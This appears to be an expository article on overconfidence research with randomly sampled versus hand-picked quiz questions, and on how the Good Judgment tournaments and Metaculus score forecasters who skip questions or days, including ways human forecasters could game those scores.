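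Quiz writers prefer questions with surprising answers. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, since almost everyone wrongly picks New York, but they would be unlikely to ask about Berlin and Rome. Suppose a quiz writer picks 20 pairs of German cities and the soccer clue gives the right answer for only 10. The same person is still 91% confident but gets only half right, and so appears overconfident by 41 points. This reverses the padding example, because someone else is adding hard questions to the record.

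Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no study of confidence in knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined class, so they ran one. They gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students also answered 300 questions about which of two cities had more inhabitants. The researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used every possible pair. They repeated the experiment with 97 other students and a new draw of 21 cities, which made 210 pairs.

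| Questions | Right answers | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, hand-picked | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Experiment 2, hand-picked | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 |

In the first experiment, the students' accuracy was 19 points higher on the random questions, but their confidence was only 4 points higher. Warning half of them about overconfidence made no difference. Offering a prize for the best performance slightly raised confidence without improving accuracy.

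The gap for the city pairs in the first experiment is small because overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out. Students were overconfident when they said they were 100% sure about a pair, as they were right 90.8% of the time, and underconfident when they gave low numbers.

The city questions also covered a narrower subject than the general-knowledge quiz. To check whether this mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions that the students had found as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and on these the overconfidence returned. Overconfidence can therefore appear on city questions too, but we can learn little about its cause from this check, because picking questions that many people got wrong can make even calibrated people look overconfident.

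The students seem to have known that quizzes are tricky. After the 50 hand-picked questions in the first experiment, they estimated that they had got about half right, which was on average only about one too low. Their average confidence in the individual answers, however, was 67%. On each block of 50 city questions, their estimates were about nine too low.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain both results by saying people judge a single answer by what they know about cities, but judge a total by their experience of earlier quizzes. That fits the numbers, but it doesn't fully excuse the students' overconfidence. Someone who expects to get only half of a quiz right has a reason to be less confident in each answer, and the students didn't make that adjustment.

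Peter Juslin of Uppsala University independently developed a similar theory. In a 1991 study, he drew questions at random from several subject areas and found that overconfidence was close to zero overall. In a 1994 paper, he attributed the usual finding of overconfidence to the informal way experimenters picked questions from almanacs.

### The hard-easy effect

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were also easier. Earlier studies had found that people tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the switch at about 75% correct. This hard-easy effect could explain why overconfidence disappeared when accuracy rose from 53% to 72%. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence when they asked people to compare US states. People got 68% of the questions right on population, but only 51% on voting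 rates and 49% on education.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, tested the objection by pooling the available studies with two-choice questions. They counted a set of questions as random only if a study's researchers had defined a class, such as all the countries in the world, and sampled from it.

| | Hand-picked (95 samples) | Random (35 samples) |
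|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Right answers | 64% | 72% |
| Average gap in points | +9 | +1 |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring its direction | 10 | 3 |

Average confidence was the same for the hand-picked and random question sets, as the theory predicts, and only accuracy differed. Juslin and colleagues then compared equally hard sets, on which people got about 65% right. Confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10 points on the hand-picked sets and 5 on the random ones, so difficulty explains only part of the difference. The comparison used only 12 random samples, and about half of the 35 random samples in the full analysis came from one laboratory in Uppsala.

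*Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports an older experiment that varied difficulty while keeping the sampling method fixed. In it, 100 students in Salzburg saw pairs drawn from a list of 286 famous people and judged which person was born earlier or which lived longer. They got 73.5% right on the birth questions and 57.1% on the harder lifespan questions, but their overconfidence was similar, at 3.3 and 5.2 points. Overconfidence was 15.4 points on the hand-picked questions in Gigerenzer and colleagues' second experiment, which were about as hard as the lifespan questions but were answered by different students.

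Much of the hard-easy effect comes from the way researchers measure it. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so people who get half the answers right cannot have an average confidence below their accuracy. Any random error in how they use the scale shows up as overconfidence, while for people who get every answer right it shows up as underconfidence.

Luck adds to the hard-easy effect. Suppose four people each have a 75% chance of getting any question right and always say 75%. Two are lucky and get 80% right, while the other two get 70%. The lucky pair seem to have had an easy test and to be underconfident by 5 points, and the unlucky pair seem to have had a hard test and to be overconfident by 5 points. The effect appears even though all four judged their chances exactly, because the same percentage of right answers is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Researchers can avoid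 this by using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

Juslin and colleagues corrected for the ends of the scale and for the double use of accuracy in 17 random samples from their own laboratory. Overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy before the corrections, and by 2.0 points after them. The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 4.7 points, so a sizeable effect is still possible. They also warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

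They didn't correct for regression to the mean, another cause of the hard-easy effect. Confidence and accuracy are imperfectly correlated, so groups with very low accuracy tend to have less extreme confidence. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the mathematical conditions for the effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. If so, finding it in an experiment reveals little about how the participants think.

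### What counts as a representative set

A researcher who draws questions at random must still choose the set to draw them from. Gigerenzer and colleagues used cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but they could have set another minimum. Hoffrage describes how the reliability of twelve clues about German cities changed across four minimums. One clue was right 77% of the time at one minimum and never right at another. A person who has learned how reliable the clues are among large cities may therefore look miscalibrated when the quiz includes smaller ones.

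Changing the country in the questions can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. In another of Hoffrage's experiments, 56 participants, mostly students in Konstanz, compared the populations of German cities and of US cities. The cities came from the 75 largest in each country, and the pairs had matching population ranks. Hoffrage expected the US questions to be much harder, but participants got 76.0% of them right, compared with 75.7% of the German ones. They had never heard of many of the US cities, which may have helped, since the cities they had heard of tended to be larger. Their average confidence was 72.3% for the US questions and 79.5% for the German ones. They were therefore underconfident by 3.7 points on the US questions and overconfident by 3.8 on the German ones, even though the sampling method was the same and the two sets were about equally hard. A person's calibration on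 one set of questions may not carry over to another.

A representative set of questions measures how well confidence works in everyday life, but it can also hide how badly confidence fails on misleading questions. Most studies before Koriat's *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018) had found that people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Koriat points out that people have adapted to the world they live in, so a representative set contains mostly questions that the majority gets right. Across 16 experiments, higher confidence went with higher accuracy on those questions, but with lower accuracy on misleading questions, which most people got wrong. Confidence was high both when nearly everyone was right and when nearly everyone was wrong.

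Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999, *Overconfidence*) found an overall tendency towards overconfidence even in three experiments designed to separate real biases from statistical effects. The tendency was small for two-choice questions, and it varied between subjects but not with difficulty.

Researchers found far more overconfidence when they asked people for a range that should contain the right answer with a given probability than when they asked two-choice questions. Moore and Healy (2008) report that when people give ranges they are 90% sure of, those ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two formats to the way random errors in judgment affect each one, though they accept that a modest bias remains for ranges. Their conclusion that there is little evidence of a general bias applies only to two-choice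 questions about general knowledge.

Klayman and colleagues found stable differences in how confident people tend to be. A more recent study, *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, looked for such differences using tasks in which performance was supposed to be random, to remove the influence of question difficulty. Two research teams that disagreed about whether overconfidence is a trait agreed on the tests in advance and gave them to 942 US adults. Those who were more confident on one task also tended to be more confident on others.

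### Whether miscalibrated people are irrational

People who are miscalibrated on a fair set of questions haven't necessarily reasoned badly. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asks when researchers can infer irrational overconfidence from poor calibration. Researchers observe how confident people are and how often they are right, but not how much confidence the evidence justifies.

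*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020), an earlier draft, describes an urn containing 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws one coin and tosses it 100 times. A rational person who hasn't seen the coin is 60% confident that each toss will land heads, but either all of the tosses will or none will. That person is certain to be badly miscalibrated despite making no mistake.

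Dorst accepts that the inference works in simple cases. Suppose a person was 80% confident in each of 50 answers to randomly chosen questions, and 35 of them (70%) were right. An observer starts out thinking that the evidence could equally well have justified any level of confidence from 60% to 99%, and counts the person as substantially overconfident if it justified less than 75%. After learning the result, the observer should raise the probability that the person was substantially overconfident from 37.5% to 78%.

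The conclusion reverses if the observer also knows that people did badly on the whole test for reasons unrelated to their rationality. If the observer therefore expects the share of right answers to be 10 percentage points lower, the same result should reduce the probability of substantial overconfidence from 37.5% to 22%. Dorst argues that low scores often have such causes, because overconfident people still tend to choose the answer their evidence favors and so get about as many right as a rational person would.

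Dorst also simulated an expert who can tell exactly how biased each of many coins is. The expert's average confidence was 72.7% on tests where they happened to guess only 60% right, and 77% on tests where they guessed 90% right, so even perfect judgment produced a hard-easy effect. But only about 0.06% of the simulated tests had scores as low as 60%, while real quizzes often have scores that low. Dorst's own three-question quiz had an average score of 44% and an average confidence of 64%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the results of most hard quizzes, and Dorst suggests that people's evidence on some subjects is misleading.

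This weakens the case that people are irrational without showing that they are rational. Whatever the reason for the miscalibration, an answer given with 80% confidence that is right 60% of the time still misleads anyone who relies on that confidence. To separate bad reasoning from misleading questions, Dorst proposes that researchers model how they built a test, predict how miscalibrated a rational person would be on it, and compare real people with that prediction. This would be difficult for many older experiments because, as Juslin and colleagues found, much less is known about how researchers chose the hand-picked questions.

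## How the Good Judgment tournaments scored people who skipped questions

Organizers of forecasting tournaments, unlike researchers who run a quiz, usually can't have everyone answer the same questions, because volunteers answer only what interests them or what they have time for. The best-known example is the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It won a tournament for university-based teams that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The project had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026).

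Participants gave probabilities for geopolitical events. They could choose which questions to attempt and how often to update their forecasts, according to *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting* (2018). *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes 2,365 forecasters and 166 questions. Half the forecasters answered 36 questions or fewer, a quarter answered at least 90, and individual totals ranged from one to all 166.

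*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes Good Judgment seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions each. After each season, the project ranked forecasters by their Brier scores, or by their earnings if they had traded in a prediction market instead. It named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. Researchers now use superforecasters as a human baseline for AI systems.

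The project's public successor, Good Judgment Open, lets anyone forecast online. Sempere and Lawsen write that its forecasters can become superforecasters by reaching the top 2% and making more than 100 predictions, and that the title brings prestige and career benefits. Clients choose the questions they want superforecasters to answer, so a ranking that rewards forecasters for choosing questions well could select the wrong people.

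### Averages over the questions people chose

The project told participants to minimize their average Brier score over the events they chose to forecast, according to *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017). Skipping a question therefore had no effect on the average, so forecasters with good scores had the incentive described earlier to avoid uncertain events. Over the first three years, participants left almost 66% of possible forecasts blank.

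A minimum number of questions reduces the role of luck. Suppose someone correctly gives a 10% chance to each of ten unrelated events. There is a 35% chance that none happens, in which case the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.01 instead of the expected 0.09. With 100 such events, the chance that none happens is about 1 in 38,000. But a minimum does little to prevent cherry-picking when the list is long, because a forecaster can reach it without answering any of the uncertain questions.

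### Skipped days

Forecasters could also skip part of a question. Questions often stayed open for months, and the project scored each person's latest forecast every day. The plain Brier score averages only the daily scores from a person's first forecast onward. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that people can therefore improve their scores by waiting for more information.

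Some researchers fill in the missing days with the crowd's average forecast for each day. This gives late starters a score for the whole life of the question, but they can still gain by waiting, because the crowd's forecast usually improves as news arrives. They also benefit from the crowd's judgment on days when they didn't forecast. As with copying the crowd, a typical participant would score at least as well on any given day by making no forecast.

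Good Judgment Open has used a different method, which Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, set out in detail. Its Accuracy Score works in three steps:

1. Each day, subtract the median Brier score of everyone with a forecast from the forecaster's own Brier score.
2. Average these differences over the days on which the forecaster took part.
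3. Multiply the result by the share of the question's days on which they took part.

A missing day counts as a tie with the median forecaster, so people who expect to beat the median benefit from starting early, and those who expect to do worse benefit from waiting or staying out.

Schuler and colleagues proposed a Quality Score that instead gives a missing day the worst possible Brier score, 1, and puts more weight on later days. The score therefore measures participation as well as accuracy. It gives forecasters a strong reason to start early, but also to enter 50% on questions they know nothing about, since a 50% forecast scores 0.25, which is much better than 1.

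In their example, four people forecast an event that happens after two days. The table adds the result of filling in the group's average forecast, and converts their Brier scores from the 0 to 2 scale to the 0 to 1 scale. Lower is better in every column.

| Forecasts | Plain Brier score | Group average filled in | Accuracy Score | Quality Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on both days | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
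| 75% on day 2 only | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.125 | 0.45 |
| 25% on both days | 0.56 | 0.56 | +0.25 | 0.56 |
| 25% on day 2 only | 0.56 | 0.41 | +0.125 | 0.74 |

The plain score doesn't account for the late start. The next two methods penalize the late starter who was right but reward the one who was wrong, and only the Quality Score penalizes both.

How a score treats missing days can affect research findings as well as rankings. In 2025, Schuler and colleagues compared several scores using data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the tournament. Earlier research had found that training and teamwork improved accuracy, but the 2025 results suggest that they may not improve foresight once the score takes timing into account.

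The study recommends a score that gives steadily more weight to later days, partly because superforecasters do especially well on it. This argument is convincing only if the original ranking, which gave less weight to timing, mostly identified the best forecasters.

### When participation weights reward false forecasts

Sempere and Lawsen found another problem with multiplying by participation in the scoring used by Good Judgment Open and related sites. A question can close early if the event happens, and the sites then calculate the share of days over this shorter period, so forecasts made at the start count for much more if the question closes soon.

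Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and that otherwise it won't happen and the question will stay open for a year. The first two weeks make up the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if not. If the forecaster says $q$ for those two weeks and 0% afterwards, the expected score is

$$0.1(1-q)^2 + 0.9 \times \frac{2}{52}\,q^2.$$

The expected score is lowest when $q$ is about 74%. The honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, while the false forecast of 74% has an expected score of 0.026. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't remove this incentive, because the forecaster can't change the crowd's score. Dividing by the question's scheduled length would remove it, because the first two weeks would then have the same weight in both cases.

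Sempere and Lawsen cite a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the early forecasts seemed too high. They doubt that anyone inflated the forecasts deliberately, and suggest that people may respond to a scoring system without realizing it. One question is weak evidence of that, because the crowd may have misjudged Thai politics.

### Standardized scores

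Researchers can adjust for the difficulty of a question by standardizing the scores on it:

$$\text{standardized score} = \frac{\text{forecaster's score} - \text{average score on the question}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on the question}}.$$

Standardizing Brier scores within each question keeps easy questions from giving everyone who answers them an advantage. If the average score on a hard question is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10, someone who scores 0.20 gets a standardized score of −1. On an easy question with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02, someone who scores 0.02 also gets −1.

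*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) used this method because users of Good Judgment Open could pick easier questions. The data covered 426,909 forecasts by 23,530 people on 441 yes-or-no questions.

Standardized scores still depend on who else answers. A forecaster can expect a better score on a question that attracts mostly beginners than on an equally hard one that attracts experts, and can therefore gain by choosing questions with weaker competition.

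Dividing by the standard deviation can also reward dishonesty. Suppose nine people forecast 25% and a tenth correctly believes the probability is 30%. If the tenth says 30%, their standardized score is −3 if the event happens and +3 if it doesn't, so the expected score is +1.2. Saying 20% reverses the signs and gives an expected score of −1.2. Lower scores are better, so the less accurate forecast has the better expected score. This happens because, when only one person disagrees, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the disagreement, so only its direction affects the score.

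Real crowds are more varied, which should reduce this effect. Forecasters also have little reason to exploit it when researchers standardize the scores afterwards, as long as the tournament itself uses a different score. Still, Lewis (2020), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, concluded that all the natural ways to compare people on Good Judgment Open could be distorted or gamed.

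### Estimating skill and difficulty together

Schools have a similar problem when they compare students who sat different tests. Item response models solve it by estimating an ability for each person and a difficulty for each question at the same time. In the simplest version, the probability $p$ of a right answer satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}.$$

A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of getting a question right if its difficulty is 0, and a 27% chance if its difficulty is 2. The model can compare two people who have no questions in common, as long as other people's answers link the two sets of questions. If people who answered both sets did much worse on the second, the model treats the second set as harder and raises the ability estimates of those who answered only that set.

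In 2016, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues adapted this idea to forecasts in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*. Their model uses the probability each person gave to the outcome that occurred. It accounts for questions becoming easier as the deadline approaches, so people who forecast early don't look worse just because they had less information. Questions that better separate good forecasters from bad ones have more influence on the estimates of ability.

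The model was tested on 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions with two possible outcomes. After 30% of the forecasts were removed at random, the model was fitted to the rest and used to predict the missing ones. It explained 43% of the variation in the missing forecasts. Even in this group of frequent participants, a model that used only the question explained about three times as much of the variation (about 15%) as one that used only the person (about 5%).

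The model's estimates were also more stable than Brier scores. In 20 trials, Merkle and colleagues rated some forecasters on ten forecasts each, then again on 66 new ones. The average correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 for the model, 0.59 for standardized Brier scores and 0.48 for plain Brier scores.

However, a stable rating isn't necessarily a good measure of accuracy. The model rewards correct forecasts near 0% or 100% and penalizes confident mistakes only lightly, so its ratings could partly reflect a lasting habit of making bold forecasts. Its ability estimates had a correlation of only −0.43 with average Brier scores, where a perfect match would be −1. The model also isn't based on a proper scoring rule, so people who knew it would determine their ranking might gain by exaggerating their confidence.

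Bo and colleagues built the Brier score into their model to avoid this mismatch. They estimate a person's ability from a weighted sum of that person's Brier scores, with more weight on questions that better distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones. They then used results from the first three years to predict the average Brier scores of 130 people in the fourth year.

| Predictor from years 1 to 3 | Share of variation in year 4 Brier scores explained |
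|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues' ability estimate | 39% |
| Average Brier score | 37% |
| Merkle and colleagues' ability estimate | 7% |
| All three together | 42% |

The new model barely improved on the plain average. But this was a weak test of whether it can correct for skipped questions, because the 130 people had answered nearly every question in the earlier years. The plain Brier scores it was meant to predict could also depend on which questions people chose to answer in the fourth year.

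Bo and colleagues also simulated 300 forecasters whose true abilities they knew, then deleted up to 80% of the forecasts. When they deleted 80% at random, the correlation between true and estimated ability fell from 0.97 to 0.88. It fell to 0.85 when the chance of a missing forecast depended on the person's ability. These results are encouraging, but neither simulation had forecasters skip the questions they personally found hard.

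The main weakness of these models is that they don't account for people choosing questions that suit their expertise. They can adjust for a question that is hard for everyone, but a specialist in African elections may find it easy to answer a question that most people find hard. If she answers only questions about African elections, a model that assigns each person a single ability will overestimate how well she would do on questions about trade. Merkle and colleagues restricted their analysis to frequent forecasters partly because their model assumes that missing forecasts carry no extra information about the people who didn't make them. They thought this assumption was unlikely to hold in the full data.

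### Question choice as a sign of skill

A scoring model can instead treat people's choice of questions as evidence of their skill. In 2017, Merkle and colleagues extended their item response model to include which questions people had selected. They found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad forecasters, and that including these selections gave better estimates of skill than using forecasts alone. If two people make similar forecasts but one answers 90 questions and the other 14, such a model can rate the first person higher.

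This is some evidence that people don't get to the top by answering a handful of easy questions. But someone can answer many questions and still avoid the hardest ones. It also doesn't show why people who answered more questions did better. Answering more questions may be useful practice, people who do badly may lose interest, or people with more free time may both answer more questions and research them better.

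Merkle and colleagues suggest that their model could encourage participation. But if a higher answer rate improves people's ratings, people also have a reason to answer carelessly or copy the crowd, which would make the number of questions answered a worse sign of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein include question selection in their list of possible signs of skill, and they address their recommendations to tournament organizers rather than to forecasters trying to improve.

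Another approach is to rely less on long forecasting records. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an article by a participant in the original project, says that identifying consistently good forecasters takes about 100 questions. It describes a newer test that uses short cognitive tasks as a preliminary indicator of skill. If everyone takes the same test, nobody can raise their score by choosing tasks, but performance on real forecasting questions is still the best evidence of skill.

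### Whether forecasters should choose their questions

A plain average Brier score discourages some of the choices Tetlock recommends. He advises forecasters to work on questions where effort is likely to improve the forecast, and effort adds little when the answer is already obvious. Suppose research moves a forecaster from 50% to the correct probability of 80%. The expected Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.16, which is useful to anyone relying on the forecast. But a forecaster whose average is 0.10 would expect to worsen it by answering, and would score better on a question about a 1% event that needs no research.

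Scores relative to the crowd fit the advice better because they reward people for choosing questions where they can correct the crowd. Free choice also lets volunteers work on subjects they know and care about, which can improve a crowd forecast even if no single member could answer every question. Free choice is harder to justify when the aim is to rank people, because Sempere and Lawsen's objection to rewarding skill at finding easier questions then applies. A tournament could let people choose questions while they contribute to the crowd forecast, then give everyone the same questions when it selects superforecasters.

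None of these studies measured whether Good Judgment forecasters deliberately picked easy questions, so it's unclear how much this matters in practice. Bo and colleagues wrote that one could "safely assume" strategic selection. Sempere and Lawsen proved that it would benefit forecasters, but didn't test how often people did it. Researchers could compare how predictable the questions each person answered and skipped looked when they opened, then check whether people chose differently under another scoring rule. A preference for easy questions alone wouldn't prove gaming, since people may know more about the subjects they find easy.

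A platform builder who replied to Sempere and Lawsen online accepted that the incentives weren't perfect, but said that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem, and that increasing participation would improve the overall forecasts more than refining the scoring rules. The many blanks in the tournament data show why an organizer might think so, but they don't show whether a forecaster was too busy to answer or was protecting a good average.

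## How Metaculus changed its scores to reward participation

Metaculus also struggled with how to get people to forecast, and for years it gave them points for answering. The site combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. More forecasts can improve the median, but a score that rewards volume is a poor guide to who forecasts well. Metaculus has since redesigned its scores to separate how much people forecast from how well they forecast.

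### Points for answering

Until late 2023, a forecast on a yes-or-no question earned

$$\text{points} = a(N) \times L + b(N) \times B,$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasters on the question. $L$ compares the forecast with chance. It is zero for a forecast of 50% and rises to 1 for a forecast of 100% that turns out right. $B$ is the result of imaginary bets against every other forecaster. The weights are $a = 45 + 15\log_2(1 + N/30)$ and $b = 30\log_2(1 + N/30)$, so comparisons with other people matter more on popular questions. The two weights are equal at 210 forecasters.

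In a bet against someone who said $c$, a person with a higher forecast wins $1-c$ if the event happens and loses $c$ if it doesn't. A person with a lower forecast loses $1-c$ if it happens and wins $c$ if it doesn't. Both parts of the formula are proper, but some forecasts won points whatever happened. Suppose half the crowd says 10%, the other half says 90%, and a newcomer who knows nothing says 50%. If the event happens, the newcomer wins 0.9 from each person in the first half and loses 0.1 to each person in the second. If it doesn't, the newcomer loses 0.1 to each person in the first half and wins 0.9 from each person in the second. Either way, the newcomer gains an average of 0.4 per bet before scaling, and $L$ is zero.

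In 2021 the online column *Mantic Monday* reported an objection by the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo. They accepted that Metaculus's scoring rule was proper but argued that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to answer and how much effort to make. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could earn more points than someone who spent an hour on one. On PredictIt, where people bet real money, careless bets would lose money.

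Aguirre replied that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, which justifies a rule that awards slightly more points than it deducts. According to *Mantic Monday*, people who want easy points do best by repeating the crowd's forecast. This leaves the forecast unchanged but makes it look more certain than it is, since a thousand people seem to have reached the same number independently. Sempere and Lawsen estimate that copying could bring a newcomer into the top 100 within months, which suggests that the points partly measured activity.

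### Separate scores for beating chance and beating other people

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced the points with two scores, both based on the log score. If $p$ is the probability a person gave to what happened, and $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the probabilities that the $n$ other forecasters gave to it, then

$$\text{Baseline score} = 100 \times (\log_2 p + 1),$$

$$\text{Peer score} = 100 \times \left(\ln p - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right).$$

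The Baseline score is zero for a forecast of 50% and approaches 100 for a confident forecast that turns out right. The Peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. The table shows both scores for a question that three people answer.

| Forecast | Baseline if it happens | Peer if it happens | Baseline if it doesn't | Peer if it doesn't |
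|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +68 | +49 | −132 | −90 |
| 60% | +26 | +6 | −32 | +14 |
| 40% | −32 | −55 | +26 | +75 |

No forecast is guaranteed to gain points under the Baseline score. A forecast of 50% scores zero, and any other forecast loses points if the outcome it rated less likely occurs. Answering more questions still helps, because the Baseline Accuracy ranking adds up the scores. Metaculus reports that the average score on yes-or-no questions was +13 as of November 2023. A person who matches that average on 1,000 questions gets 13,000 points, nearly twice as many as someone who averages +68 on 100 questions. Metaculus intended this ranking for people who like to answer everything, and created the Peer Accuracy ranking for those who research fewer questions in depth.

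The two scores give people very different reasons to answer a question. In the next table, the forecaster knows the correct probability and reports it, up to Metaculus's limit of 99.9%. All the other forecasters give the same number.

| Question | Correct probability | Others say | Expected Baseline score | Expected Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already settled, and everyone knows | 100% | 99.9% | +100 | 0 |
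| Already settled, but others are out of date | 100% | 80% | +100 | +22 |
| Easy | 95% | 90% | +71 | +2 |
| Hard, and others are right | 60% | 60% | +3 | 0 |
| Hard, and others are wrong | 60% | 40% | +3 | +8 |

Someone who wants a high Baseline total should answer all five questions, but a settled question adds more than 30 times as much as a hard one. The Peer score, like other relative scores, gives no credit for padding. It rewards people for finding questions on which others are wrong, including settled questions that others have neglected.

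### The minimum behind the Peer Accuracy ranking

According to its account of the trade-offs, Metaculus first tried ranking people by their average Peer score, and the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then tried requiring at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Moving the threshold produced new winners who had barely passed it. Luck is the more likely cause, since it matters more in short records. Strategic stopping is unlikely because Metaculus seems to have been testing thresholds on existing records.

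The solution was imputation, which means filling in a score for a question that someone didn't answer. Anyone with fewer than 40 questions received enough imaginary questions with a score of zero to bring the total to 40. Since 2024 the minimum has been 30, and Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* gives the current formula as

$$\text{Peer Accuracy} = \frac{\text{sum of Peer scores}}{\text{sum of coverages, or 30 if that is larger}}.$$

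Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime during which a person had an active forecast, though machine-learning papers use the word for the share of questions that a model answers. Someone who averages +60 on five questions with full coverage gets 300/30 = +10, while someone who averages +20 on 30 questions gets +20.

The minimum also changes which questions are worth answering. A person who averages +20 on 20 fully covered questions has a Peer Accuracy of 13.3. Adding a question with a score of +5 raises this to 13.5, because the denominator stays at 30. A person who averages +20 on 40 questions would fall to 19.6 by adding the same question. People below the minimum therefore benefit from any question on which they expect to beat the others. Once above it, they benefit only from questions on which they expect to beat their own average, which is the selectivity that Sempere and Lawsen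 described for average relative scores.

Metaculus concedes that strategic users "may be discouraged from participating in some questions" because the ranking uses an average. It considered letting users permanently exclude a question from their Peer Accuracy, but only before their first forecast on it. They could then contribute to the crowd forecast on any question without risking their average. Users couldn't hide a failure afterwards, but they could openly choose which questions counted towards their ranking, so the ranking would be an even poorer guide to how they would do on other questions.

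### Scoring every day of a question

Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands and averages the scores over the whole time the question is scheduled to be open. A person gets zero for the time before their first forecast. In an example from Metaculus, a question is open for five days and the event happens. Someone who makes no forecast on the first day, then forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth, gets daily Baseline scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. People who expect to score above zero therefore have a reason to start early.

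The first version of Peer Accuracy discouraged people from joining a question late. Suppose someone with an average of +20 on 40 questions joins another halfway through and performs just as well from then on. They score only +10 on that question, because the half they missed counts as zero, and their average drops to 19.8. The current formula divides by coverage, so the average stays at 20.

Dividing by coverage can give forecasters a reason to leave a question early. Metaculus lets people withdraw a forecast, after which they earn neither scores nor coverage on the question until they forecast again. This is useful for people who don't have time to update their forecasts. But suppose a forecaster spots an error in the crowd's forecast and the crowd then corrects it. The forecaster now expects a Peer score of zero for the remaining days, and can keep a good average from falling by withdrawing.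 Withdrawing doesn't erase bad scores the forecaster has already earned.

Some questions close early because the event happens. As the previous section showed, dividing a forecaster's total score by the shorter period can reward false forecasts, so Metaculus fills the rest of the scheduled period with scores of zero. In its example, a person has a 20% chance of being fired at a performance review this week and, if they survive it, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. Without the zeros, this forecast has an expected Baseline score of +36, but forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68. With the zeros, the expected scores are +56 for the honest forecast and +48 for the exaggerated one. The disadvantage is that people who correctly predict an early event get a surprisingly small score.

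Early closing can distort a ranking based on many questions in the same way. Metaculus gives the example of ten five-year questions, each of which has a 50% chance of resolving "yes" this week and will otherwise resolve "no" after five years. Someone who says 99% on all ten will look very accurate next week, because about five questions will have resolved, all of them "yes". The resolved questions are a biased sample, even though nobody cherry-picked them. Metaculus therefore assigns each question to a ranking period by its scheduled closing date and keeps it there if it closes early.

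### Copying the crowd

When Metaculus announced the new scores, a commenter asked whether people could collect endless Baseline points by repeating the crowd forecast. Metaculus agreed that always copying the crowd would earn a high Baseline Accuracy score. It said that hiding the crowd forecast when a question opens reduces the problem somewhat, and that it would monitor how people behaved. It was also considering accuracy measures that leave out forecasts equal or close to the crowd's.

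The hidden period usually lasts two or three days, but can last weeks on some tournament questions. It also stops the first few forecasts from influencing later ones. Under the older tournament rules, Metaculus could give this period more weight than its length alone would. If it counted for half of a question's coverage, someone who waited to see the crowd forecast could get at most 50% coverage, however early the forecast appeared. Without the extra weight, someone who copied the crowd forecast after a three-day hidden period could still get almost full coverage on a question that stays open for a year.

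Copying can also earn Peer points, even though the scores on each question add up to zero. In the table with three forecasters, the person who said 60% gained whether or not the event happened, because one of the two extreme forecasts was always badly wrong and lowered the others' average log score. This is the log-score version of the copying theorem. Metaculus acknowledges that the Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score, because it is better than most of the forecasts that go into it.

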